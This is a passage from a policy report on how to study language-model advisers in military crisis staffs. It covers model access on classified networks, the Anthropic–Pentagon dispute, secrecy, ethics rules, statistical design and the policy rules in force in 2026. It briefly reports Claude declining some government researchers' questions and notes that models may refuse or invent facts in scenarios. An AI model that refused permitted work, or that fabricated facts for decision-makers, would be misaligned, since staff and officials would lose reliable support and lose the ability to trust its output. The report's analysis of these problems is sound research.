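The entry for Maven is based on remarks by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him as saying that users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster than either. Michael gave no measurements, and he had an interest in showing that the move away from Claude was going well.

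Public information about allies is less complete. NATO bought a version of Maven in 2025, and France's armed forces ministry has an agreement with the French developer Mistral. OpenAI lists partnerships with Japan, South Korea and Germany, but Broadband Breakfast describes these as cyber defence work. None of this shows which model a British or Canadian crisis staff could consult on a secret network. Researchers planning a multinational study should therefore ask each ministry which model and version its staff can use, and on which network, before settling the design.

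Researchers would need more than an account on an approved platform. One official told Vincent that GenAI.mil had no API, the connection through which a program can send a model thousands of questions automatically. Without one, researchers would have to type a staff's query 20 times to run it 20 times. Some teams evidently have better access. In November, MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* reported that a Pentagon task force was using GenAI.mil and Maven to build tools for units. A study would need help from a team like this.

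Wide access also makes it harder to find staffs that work without AI. Another official told Vincent that subordinates could not bring a product into the office unless they had run it through AI at least once. Officers from such an office would be out of practice at working without a model, and some might use one on their phones during a study. Researchers can collect phones, but they may soon be unable to recruit a comparison group that has never used a language model.

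### The dispute over Claude

Claude was the first AI system on the US military's classified network, according to *Anthropic says the Pentagon’s supply chain risk label will have less business* (Gold, 2026). Anthropic wanted its contract to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon demanded that it allow all lawful uses. After the talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk in March 2026 under two laws, and Anthropic sued.

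The courts have disagreed. A district judge in California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that an appeals court sided with the Pentagon on 25 September. The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the California case concerned a law that applies only when the supplier has a bad motive. Two of the three appeals judges read the law in their case as requiring only a reasonable finding of risk. They found that the government had met this standard with evidence that Claude had declined some questions from researchers at a government agency and that Anthropic had objected that one possible military operation would breach its terms of use.

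The Pentagon has since stopped using Anthropic's products, a spokesperson said in MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk*. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse judged a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, and researchers should not plan around either outcome.

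For now, a study under a Pentagon contract can't use Claude. A study with other funding probably can, even at a university that has defence contracts. According to Gold, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told customers in March that the designation restricted Claude only "as a direct part of" contracts with the department. That is the company's interpretation, and Steptoe notes that the department has told certain contractors to remove Anthropic's products from some systems. A university should take legal advice before letting serving officers use Claude in a session while on duty.

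OpenAI also sets limits, and says that its Pentagon contracts allow no use of its technology for "high-stakes automated decisions". A staff study appears to respect that limit, since officers make every recommendation and a human leader decides. The Telegraph India's *Pentagon signs deals with top AI firms for classified networks* relays a report that Google's agreement permits "any lawful government purpose". These terms apply to government contracts, whereas a university with a commercial account has to follow the supplier's ordinary usage rules. It should get the supplier's written permission for the scenarios and a promise that the same model version will remain available until the last session.

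Refusals can also distort the results. If the commercial model refuses to discuss firing on Kestrian missile boats and the military version answers, a study with the commercial model may underestimate how much the deployed adviser influences a staff. Researchers should test for refusals in the pilot and then count them as an outcome, because an adviser that stops answering halfway through a crisis also affects the staff.

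### How secrecy blocks a study

If the scenario comes from a real war plan, only officers with the right clearance can take part, usually from one country, and nobody else can repeat the study. Using fictional states removes most of this problem, unless the scenario includes classified details, such as a real frigate's true radar range.

A study that uses real secret reports needs a classified network, because nobody may load them into a commercial model. Even harmless documents can become sensitive when combined. Garrett Lee of Broadcom, which sells security software, described a hypothetical case in MeriTalk in which a model reads maintenance, supply and deployment records and works out which units will struggle over the next 60 days, although no single record contains that assessment. A study's logs could contain similar inferences, and officials might restrict access to them after the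 sessions have finished. This is much less likely if the study uses invented data.

The tool's configuration includes its instructions, the documents it can search and the exact model version. Some of this may be secret, and some may be the supplier's commercial property. Outsiders who can't see it have trouble interpreting the result. In Elbaum and Panter's experiment, adding fewer than 50 words to the instructions more than halved a model's escalation score. If a ministry published an adviser's effect but kept its instructions secret, readers couldn't tell whether the effect came from the model or from instructions that could easily be changed.

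A study's results can be sensitive even when everything else about it is public. Suppose officers tend to believe false reports that the model describes as confirmed by two sources. An adversary who learned this would know what to plant. Researchers could publish how often officers missed errors and tell only the ministry which errors they missed most often.

Officials also classify more than they need to. ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* quotes a memo of 5 October 2026 in which the deputy secretary complained that outdated procedures lead to incorrect classifications and trap vital data. An Air Force notice from August described high error rates and frequent overclassification. The memo orders a trial of AI tools to help with classification, but a study can't wait for them. The researchers and the ministry should agree in writing, before the first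 session, which numbers they will release, who may object and by what date, so that officials can't base these decisions on whether the results are embarrassing.

Without such an agreement, outsiders may learn very little. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) drew on records that The Intercept obtained only by suing. Senator Warren's office, in its *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), pressed the department about disclosing to Congress and the public how it uses these tools.

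### Officers as research participants

An officer may find it hard to refuse a request from a superior, so research with military personnel has extra rules. The US Defense Department applies the Common Rule, the federal policy on research with people, and adds its own requirements in Instruction 3216.02. An ethics board normally reviews the study, superiors may not pressure subordinates to take part, and researchers generally can't pay personnel who take part while on duty. Britain's Ministry of Defence has its own research ethics committee. Researchers who recruit officers from both countries should allow time for approval in each.

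Some staff studies may qualify for a lighter review. The Common Rule exempts certain brief and harmless experiments with adults who agree in advance, and gives playing an online game as an example. An experiment that deceives people loses this exemption unless they have agreed beforehand to be misled. If a study uses planted errors, the consent form could state that some information in the exercise will be false, without revealing which items or singling out the model. This warning would probably make officers a little more alert than they are at work, but it would do so in both the assisted and unassisted staffs.

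The main risk to participants is damage to their careers. A major who misses a planted error in front of colleagues may worry about the next appraisal. Researchers should store names apart from results and give commanders only group figures. At a college, students who decline should be able to do an ordinary class exercise instead, with no effect on their grades. Each session also needs a reserve officer, because a staff of five can't easily continue with four if someone withdraws.

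An organiser can sometimes legitimately avoid these rules by calling the event training or a product test, but a study designed to publish general findings about how officers behave is normally research, whatever it is called. In the United States, classified research with people needs further approval, which is a good reason to keep the classified part of a study small.

### A large open study and a small classified one

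Most of these obstacles affect only the deployed tool and real data, so researchers can divide the work into two studies. The first would be large and unclassified, using fictional states, a commercial model and officers from several countries. Researchers would publish everything from it except the details of the most effective errors. They would then run a small classified replication with the deployed tool and publish only whether the replication's estimated effect fell within the first study's confidence interval.

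DASH offers a precedent for the open layer. The commander of its host squadron told Henley that the series is "intentionally a low barrier for entry" on classification, so that allies can join. According to ExecutiveGov, the organisers also built the framework so that tools validated there can move securely to classified networks. The series has no published check on whether crews behave the same way once the tools have moved.

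To see how much an outsider could learn from the published verdict, suppose the open study has 54 staffs per arm, each playing two scenarios, and that unassisted staffs escalate in 20% of cases and assisted staffs in 40%. The estimated effect is then 20 percentage points. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 6 to 34 points, using the correlation of 0.3 between a staff's decisions assumed earlier. The next table gives the approximate chance that the classified estimate falls inside that interval, depending on the deployed tool's true effect and the size of the replication.

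| True effect of the deployed tool | 12 staffs per arm | 30 staffs per arm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 22% |
| 20 points, as in the open study | 64% | 86% |
| 40 points | 32% | 25% |

With 12 staffs per arm, or 120 cleared officers, a result "within the interval" is only about twice as likely if the deployed adviser has the same effect as the commercial one as it is if the deployed adviser has no effect, so the result is weak evidence of a match. With 30 staffs per arm it is about four times as likely, but the ministry would have to find 300 cleared officers. The replication can reveal a large difference between the two advisers or make a close match more credible, but it can't establish that they are the same.

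A verdict of "outside the interval" has a worse defect, because it could mean either that the deployed tool has no effect on escalation or that it doubles the effect, and these call for opposite responses. The ministry should therefore also publish whether the estimate was above or below the interval. An adversary would learn almost nothing from this about how the tool works.

Even then, an outsider could not tell why the results differed if the classified sessions changed the model, the scenario, the data and the officers all at once. The replication should begin with the same Averne scenario on the classified network, since moving fictional, unclassified papers onto a secret system is much easier than moving secret papers off one. If similar officers were randomly assigned in the same way, a difference at this stage would suggest that the tool was responsible. A later session could add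 real data. Even if the average effects matched, the two advisers could be making different mistakes. For instance, one might invent treaties while the other overlooks retracted reports.

The study design must also prevent the ministry from publishing good verdicts and withholding bad ones. Before the classified sessions, the researchers can deposit the analysis program and the open study's interval with an outside body, such as an AI testing institute. A research centre analyst with security clearance would run the program, and the ministry would commit to releasing the verdict by a fixed date. If it released nothing by then, readers could suspect that the verdict was bad.

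Getting the tool and the sessions approved may take longer than running the sessions. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks* describes a memo of 27 October 2026 in which the Pentagon asks an advisory board whether the services could share security approvals for commercial products. If they could, a research centre might take one approved tool to several commands without a separate approval for each.

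### Who should pay?

The programme office that bought the adviser is the easiest source of funding but the least suitable funder to control the study. Even honest staff can bias the result in the office's favour by choosing scenarios that suit the tool, scheduling the test after a favourable update, or comparing the best tool with typical human performance, as in the published DASH 3 figures.

In 1983, Congress responded to a similar conflict of interest in weapons testing by creating a Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office assesses new systems independently of the people who buy them. That office would be a natural sponsor, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut it to fewer than 50 people in 2025, so it would probably have to hire a research centre to do the work. Research foundations or several allied ministries could fund the unclassified part. Developers can provide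 their models for free as long as the contract gives them no say over publication.

Officers' time may be harder to find than money. If 540 officers each spend half a day in training and a full day on two scenarios, the open study would take 810 officer-days, or about three and a half working years. Four countries could share the load by contributing 27 staffs each, which would provide the required 108. Each country should randomly assign its own staffs to both arms, so that differences between national styles do not look like effects of the model.

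### Repeating the study when the model changes

A single study would soon be out of date. Between December 2025 and October 2026, GenAI.mil went from offering models from one supplier to offering models from three, and the Pentagon replaced Claude in Maven. Michael told reporters that the leading model changes every month, "maybe every week". Researchers who spent a year recruiting staffs to test one adviser could easily publish their results after the ministry had stopped using it.

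A standing panel of staffs would save recruiting time. The same 108 staffs could meet once a year under existing ethics approval, with new scenarios each time. Officers change posts every few years, so perhaps a third of the panel would need replacing each year. According to ExecutiveGov, DASH already has government-owned software that runs competing companies' tools in one test environment, so a panel could switch advisers without learning a new interface.

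The panel could not retest every update with people. Suppose unassisted staffs escalate in 20% of crises and uptake is 50%. If an update makes the model recommend escalation in 60% of cases instead of 40%, the earlier formula predicts that staffs using the model will escalate in 40% of crises instead of 30%. A study would need about 230 staffs per arm to detect that difference directly, even if each staff worked through two scenarios.

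Researchers could detect a change in the advice far more cheaply by putting the briefings and questions from earlier sessions to each new version of the model hundreds of times. If the frequency of any recommendation changed by more than an agreed amount, say ten percentage points, they would convene the panel early. But a new version might argue for the same recommendations more persuasively. Staffs would then follow them more often, and the reruns would not detect it, so the annual session with real staffs would still be necessary.

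One arm of the panel should use the same adviser every year. A commercial supplier may withdraw an old version, but researchers can download an open-weight model, keep a copy and run it themselves. If staffs with this unchanged adviser escalated in 30% of crises one year and 45% the next, a change in the model could not explain the increase. The scenarios might have become harsher, or the officers might have grown used to taking a machine's advice.

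## Which results would change policy?

American officials already allow military personnel to use language models for unclassified office work, but have been less clear about what a staff may do with one in a crisis. The staff in the Averne collision could ask a model to find the damaging entry in the steering log, to summarise the reports, or to recommend what the frigate should do next. A ministry could allow the first two and forbid the third. It would also have to decide how much training officers need, whether the screen must link each claim to its source, what tests a model must pass first, and whether the staff must tell the prime minister which advice came from a model. Evidence can settle these questions only where existing rules leave them open.

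### The rules in late 2026

The main US rule on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems and requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. A model that drafts options for a staff is not a weapon system, so the directive hardly affects it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* discusses treating the software-driven kill chain, the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. That definition might bring targeting software under the directive, but probably not a model that helps word a message to Kestria.

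In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review it every year. The update was still pending in late July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. A search in late November found no published replacement.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) matters more for a model adviser because it covers AI throughout national security work. It requires agencies to adopt the newest models quickly and to make sure their AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Standard testing methods and a training curriculum were due within 120 days. Commentators disagree about the direction of policy. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift from governance first to speed first, while Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals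 More Cautious AI Governance*, sees a more cautious administration. The memorandum gives both views some support. But it defines all four required qualities as properties of the system, so a model could have every one of them and still lead a hurried staff to a worse decision.

The rules on nuclear weapons have a similar gap. The US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 makes it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions, but this does not cover advice. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) cites a 2022 paper by France, Britain and the United States, and a November 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi that humans should control nuclear weapons. In the 2022 paper, the three countries promise human control and involvement in actions "critical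 to informing" nuclear decisions, which includes staff work. But an officer who reads a model's summary of warning data and passes it on is involved, even if he would not have noticed an error in it.

A 2024 framework under President Biden barred agencies from removing people from those same steps. NSPM-11 rescinded Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance", which appears to include the framework. Losing that rule may matter less than it seems. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) argues that requiring a human creates a false sense of security, because putting a person in front of a machine does not by itself reduce the risk.

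Congress has so far legislated more on assessing AI models than on using them as advisers. According to LawAI, the defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires a committee of senior officials to set policy on advanced AI, and also requires a standard framework for assessing the models the Pentagon uses. Results from a staff study could go into that framework without a new law.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defense authorization bill for fiscal year 2027 would add a ban on using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon" and create a repository of failures and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It would not ban AI from nuclear targeting. The House draft does not strengthen the rules on human oversight of autonomous weapons, according to *Senate NDAA Draft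 Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons* by ARI, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules.

None of this is law yet. The House passed its version in July, but Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's in protest over the war with Iran, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reported that negotiators were still working on a final text in late November. Much of the Senate language came from a bill by Jack Reed, who is in line to chair the committee from January after the midterm elections (Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout*, 2026), so he could revive any provisions that the negotiators drop.

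Written rules also need people to apply them. In October the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, published a survey of officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not match the department's tenets for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the project once in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some projects were at an early stage, and ten is a small sample. The division that helps teach the tenets had also filled only three of its ten posts, so if a study recommended better training, there might be too few staff to provide it.

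None of these public texts requires a staff to tell its leader which advice came from a model. The Pentagon has a stricter rule for software. Since 8 September, developers have had to treat AI-generated code as unverified input and record which models and versions they used, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. A ministry could apply the same two requirements to a crisis briefing.

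### Which result supports which response?

Some policy changes do little harm if the study turns out to be wrong. Adding a day of training would waste only that day, but a ministry that widens use of the models may find it hard to go back once officers are out of the habit of working without them. Wider use should therefore require stronger evidence. The thresholds in the table are judgements, and the calculations behind them assume 54 staffs per arm, two scenarios per staff and the earlier correlation of 0.3.

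| Result | Response it supports | Size and certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Assisted staffs escalate more, whatever the deadline | Switch off recommendations in crises and retest with other instructions | An increase of at least 10 percentage points |
| They escalate more only under the short deadline | Limit use in fast crises, or keep the longer deadline | A direct test shows a larger increase under the short deadline |
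| They miss planted errors | More training, links to sources, or a second human source | At least a fifth of errors reach the leader; a rough estimate is enough |
| They make better decisions than unassisted staffs | Wider use, for the tasks tested | A 95% interval that excludes zero, repeated with the deployed tool |
| An extra human analyst helps as much | Choose on cost and availability | The two effects differ by no more than about 10 points |
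| Document search helps as much | Allow search and withhold recommendations | As for the analyst |

The 10-point threshold for escalation balances the risk of withdrawing an adviser that has no effect against the risk of keeping one that increases escalation. If unassisted staffs escalate in 20% of cases and the adviser has no effect, about 5% of studies would still show an increase of 10 points or more by chance. If the adviser actually raises escalation by 20 points, about 7% of studies would show an increase of less than 10 points. A higher threshold would make the first mistake less likely and the second more likely.

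To learn whether time pressure changes the model's effect on escalation, researchers have to test the difference between its effects under short and long deadlines. Suppose assisted staffs escalate 18 percentage points more often than unassisted staffs under the short deadline, which is statistically significant, and 15 points more often under the long one, which is not. Officials might conclude that the model is dangerous only in fast crises, although the two increases are almost equal. Testing the difference takes more staffs than testing either increase alone. If the adviser adds 20 points under the short deadline and nothing under the long one, a study with 54 staffs per arm has only about a 54% chance of detecting the difference. About 100 per arm would raise the chance to 80%. A ministry could reasonably limit the model temporarily on weaker evidence, since officers would keep document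 search and could regain the other functions later.

If 22 of 54 staffs pass on a planted false claim, the true rate could be anywhere from about 28% to 54%, and even the lower figure would justify action. The remedy depends on where the staff went wrong. If nobody opened the standing orders, according to the logs, a link beside the claim may help more than a lecture on automation bias. If the legal adviser found the contradiction but kept quiet, the chief of staff needs to run the discussion differently. Any second source used to check a claim should be a person or an original document, because another model may accept the same false claim, as GPT-3.5 usually did in Tao's test. A retest should confirm that the remedy leads staffs to reject more errors without rejecting more good advice.

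To test whether the adviser improves decisions, the study would measure the share of recommendations outside the range that specialists had called acceptable. If unassisted staffs fall outside it 40% of the time, assisted staffs would have to do so about 14 points less often for the 95% interval to exclude zero. Officials would also want to know that escalation had not increased, but a study of this size could rule out only large increases. If the adviser has no effect on escalation, the study has an 80% chance of ruling out increases larger than about 17 points. To have the same chance of ruling out increases larger than 10 points, it would need about 163 staffs per arm. Wider use should therefore begin with the tasks that showed a benefit, and someone should keep checking what staffs recommend.

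It is also hard to establish that the model and a human analyst perform equally well. If 20% of recommendations were unacceptable in both arms, the 95% interval for the difference would still extend about 12 points in each direction, so one of them could be considerably better. A true match would weaken the case for the model but not eliminate it, because a ministry may have no spare analyst at three in the morning. However, an analyst can do things the model can't, such as phone a colleague in the allied ministry and ask what the offer of a private message means.

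Disclosure is easier to study, because each leader can read several short briefings alone. Researchers would randomly vary whether a briefing marks the passages that a model wrote, and include both correct and incorrect advice. In the Israeli experiments, soldiers were less willing to act on information from a machine, so a label might make leaders doubt all the advice it covers, correct or not. If labels lead leaders to question incorrect advice more than correct advice, the ministry should require them. If labels reduce trust in both equally, it may be better to require a record that investigators can consult afterwards.

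### Why rare disasters resist measurement

Officials most want to know whether an adviser makes nuclear war more likely, but staff games can't measure this directly. If each game has a probability *p* of nuclear use and the games are independent, the probability of seeing none in 60 games is (1 − *p*)^60, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 4.9%. Sixty games without nuclear use are therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate of about 5%. If a country went through four crises in 20 years, each as severe as the one in the game, a 5% risk in each would mean a 19% chance of at least one nuclear use.

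If no staff uses a nuclear weapon in any game, the 95% upper limit on the rate of nuclear use is roughly three divided by the number of games. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 games and 15,000 officers in staffs of five. With no nuclear use among either assisted or unassisted staffs, comparing the two groups would not show whether assistance raises or lowers the rate.

Researchers can instead measure the mistakes that would have to come before a nuclear strike on a false alarm. Suppose a staff must believe the alarm, recommend a strike, and persuade the leader. Suppose also that staffs believe a false alarm 10% of the time without the model and 20% of the time with it. If, in both groups, 15% of the staffs that believe the alarm recommend a strike and the leader approves 10% of those recommendations, the risk of a strike after a false alarm is 0.15% without the model and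 0.30% with it. With one scenario per staff, a study would need about 15,600 staffs per arm to detect that difference by counting strikes, but about 200 per arm to detect the difference in belief.

This argument depends on the later steps staying the same. A model might also write a more persuasive briefing, leading the leader to approve more often, or it might list reasons for doubt that stop the staff from recommending a strike. Researchers should measure as many steps as they can and state what they assumed about the rest. The leader's approval is the hardest step to measure, because no exercise reproduces what a president would feel when asked to launch.

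Real incidents can fill in some of the steps. Horowitz recounts how a Soviet warning system reported an American nuclear attack in 1983, and how the officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction instead. A record of near misses would include the machine's error and Petrov's judgement, which a count of nuclear launches would omit. The repository in the Senate draft could collect such cases if units report mistakes that did no damage.

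### Has evidence like this changed policy before?

The clearest precedents come from human factors, the study of how people make mistakes with equipment and procedures. In 1947 the psychologists Paul Fitts and Richard Jones analysed 460 accounts of errors by US military pilots using aircraft controls. In about half, the pilot had confused one control with another, such as the flap lever with the landing gear lever. Design standards later required different shapes for those two levers. The link between the finding and the remedy is easy to follow, although the study was not the only reason for the change, since other psychologists had proposed similar ones during the war.

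A closer parallel is the US Navy's policy on sleep. Researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School spent years comparing crews on different watch schedules at sea, and found that sailors slept better and stayed more alert when their watches fell at the same hours each day. The surface fleet made such schedules mandatory in 2017, after two collisions had killed 17 sailors. Government auditors later found that many crews were still short of sleep. The research may not have been enough to change the rule without the collisions, but it meant that a tested remedy was ready when the Navy wanted one.

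Kahn gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, who must not touch the control stick during a catapult launch because the flight computer sets the angle more reliably and manual corrections make a crash more likely. Under the flight manual, pilots must "remain out of the loop" but monitor the launch closely. The rule is good evidence that a military service will limit human control where the machine does better, although Kahn does not trace it to a particular experiment.

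Wargames have a weaker record. The European Leadership Network credits Proud Prophet with helping to change US nuclear policy, but much of what is known about the game's influence comes from people who took part. President Reagan had said publicly in April 1982, more than a year before the game, that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Officials have sometimes ignored a game's results. In the Pentagon's Sigma II-64 game in September 1964, bombing North Vietnam failed to make it give up, but the United States began a sustained bombing campaign six months later.

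These few cases are not a random sample, but they suggest that officials act more readily on a finding with a specific and affordable remedy than on one that implies their strategy is wrong. If a study showed that officers catch twice as many errors when each claim links to its source, officials would probably change the software. A finding that language-model advisers make crisis staffs more aggressive would need more support before officials acted on it, because it would threaten a programme with money and reputations behind it.

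### Objections to relying on staff studies

Research could still change policy if agencies adopt language models before the studies are finished, because agencies go on changing settings, training and permissions after they buy a tool, and NSPM-11 requires them to review their AI guidance every year. For general office use, adoption will come before the research, and no study will delay it. Elbaum and Panter call the spread of language models through national security agencies inevitable, given how many officials want them, and Defense Secretary Hegseth complained in September that war was changing "faster than the process to support it" (The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*). A ministry could also learn from the rollout itself if it can't give a crisis adviser to every command at once. It could choose the order at random and compare commands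 that have the tool with those still waiting.

Horowitz gives another reason to keep studying a tool after adoption. New technologies often go through a period of hype, when users trust them too much, and a later period when users distrust them despite improvements. A study from the first period might show automation bias, and one from the second aversion. A permanent ban or approval based on either study could be wrong within a few years.

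Sceptics also point out that games do not predict wars, which is a good reason to ignore a staff study's estimate of how often real governments would escalate. Comparing assisted and unassisted staffs avoids much of this problem, but real fear might make officers rely more heavily on a model's advice or reject it, and either reaction could change the size of the effect or even reverse it. A ministry can partly check this through silent deployment, which means running the model during real crises but hiding its advice from the staff. Investigators could then see how often the model recommended something harsher than the staff chose, but not whether the staff would have followed the advice.

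The most practical worry is that agencies will suppress unfavourable results. Publication agreements can reduce this risk, but an unpublished study can still change policy if the people who control the policy see its results. Congress can require a classified report to its defence committees, and the GAO survey shows that auditors can obtain awkward answers from inside weapons programmes. Such a report would still leave allies and outside researchers unaware of mistakes they might repeat.

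### Committing to a response in advance

Officials who have seen a result can find a reason to disregard it, such as an outdated model or an unrealistic scenario. A ministry can make this harder by stating its response before the first session. It might promise that if assisted staffs escalate at least 10 percentage points more often than unassisted staffs, it will switch off the model's recommendations for crisis staffs within 60 days, until a new version passes the same test. In the United States, the senior committee that Congress created in the 2026 act could make such a promise and tie it to the date of a yearly review.

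The promise should not bind the ministry automatically, because a study can go wrong. It could apply only if the study passes checks that the researchers also fix in advance: most assisted staffs opened the model, the judges could not tell which staffs had it, and the supplier did not change the version halfway through. If the study passes and the ministry still wants to depart from its promise, it should have to explain why. NSPM-11 already has a similar procedure for contractors. An agency may keep a company whose conduct repeatedly violates the policy only under a waiver of at most a year, which the agency head must report in writing within 30 days.

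With advance commitments, the office that runs the programme would also know which result it had to avoid, and may be tempted to choose easy scenarios. The sponsor should therefore have someone outside that office approve the scenarios and thresholds. The commitment has to cover an unclear result, which is quite likely with 108 staffs. A sensible default in that case would be to keep the tasks already permitted, add no new ones, and forbid the ministry or the supplier to describe the adviser as cleared for crises.
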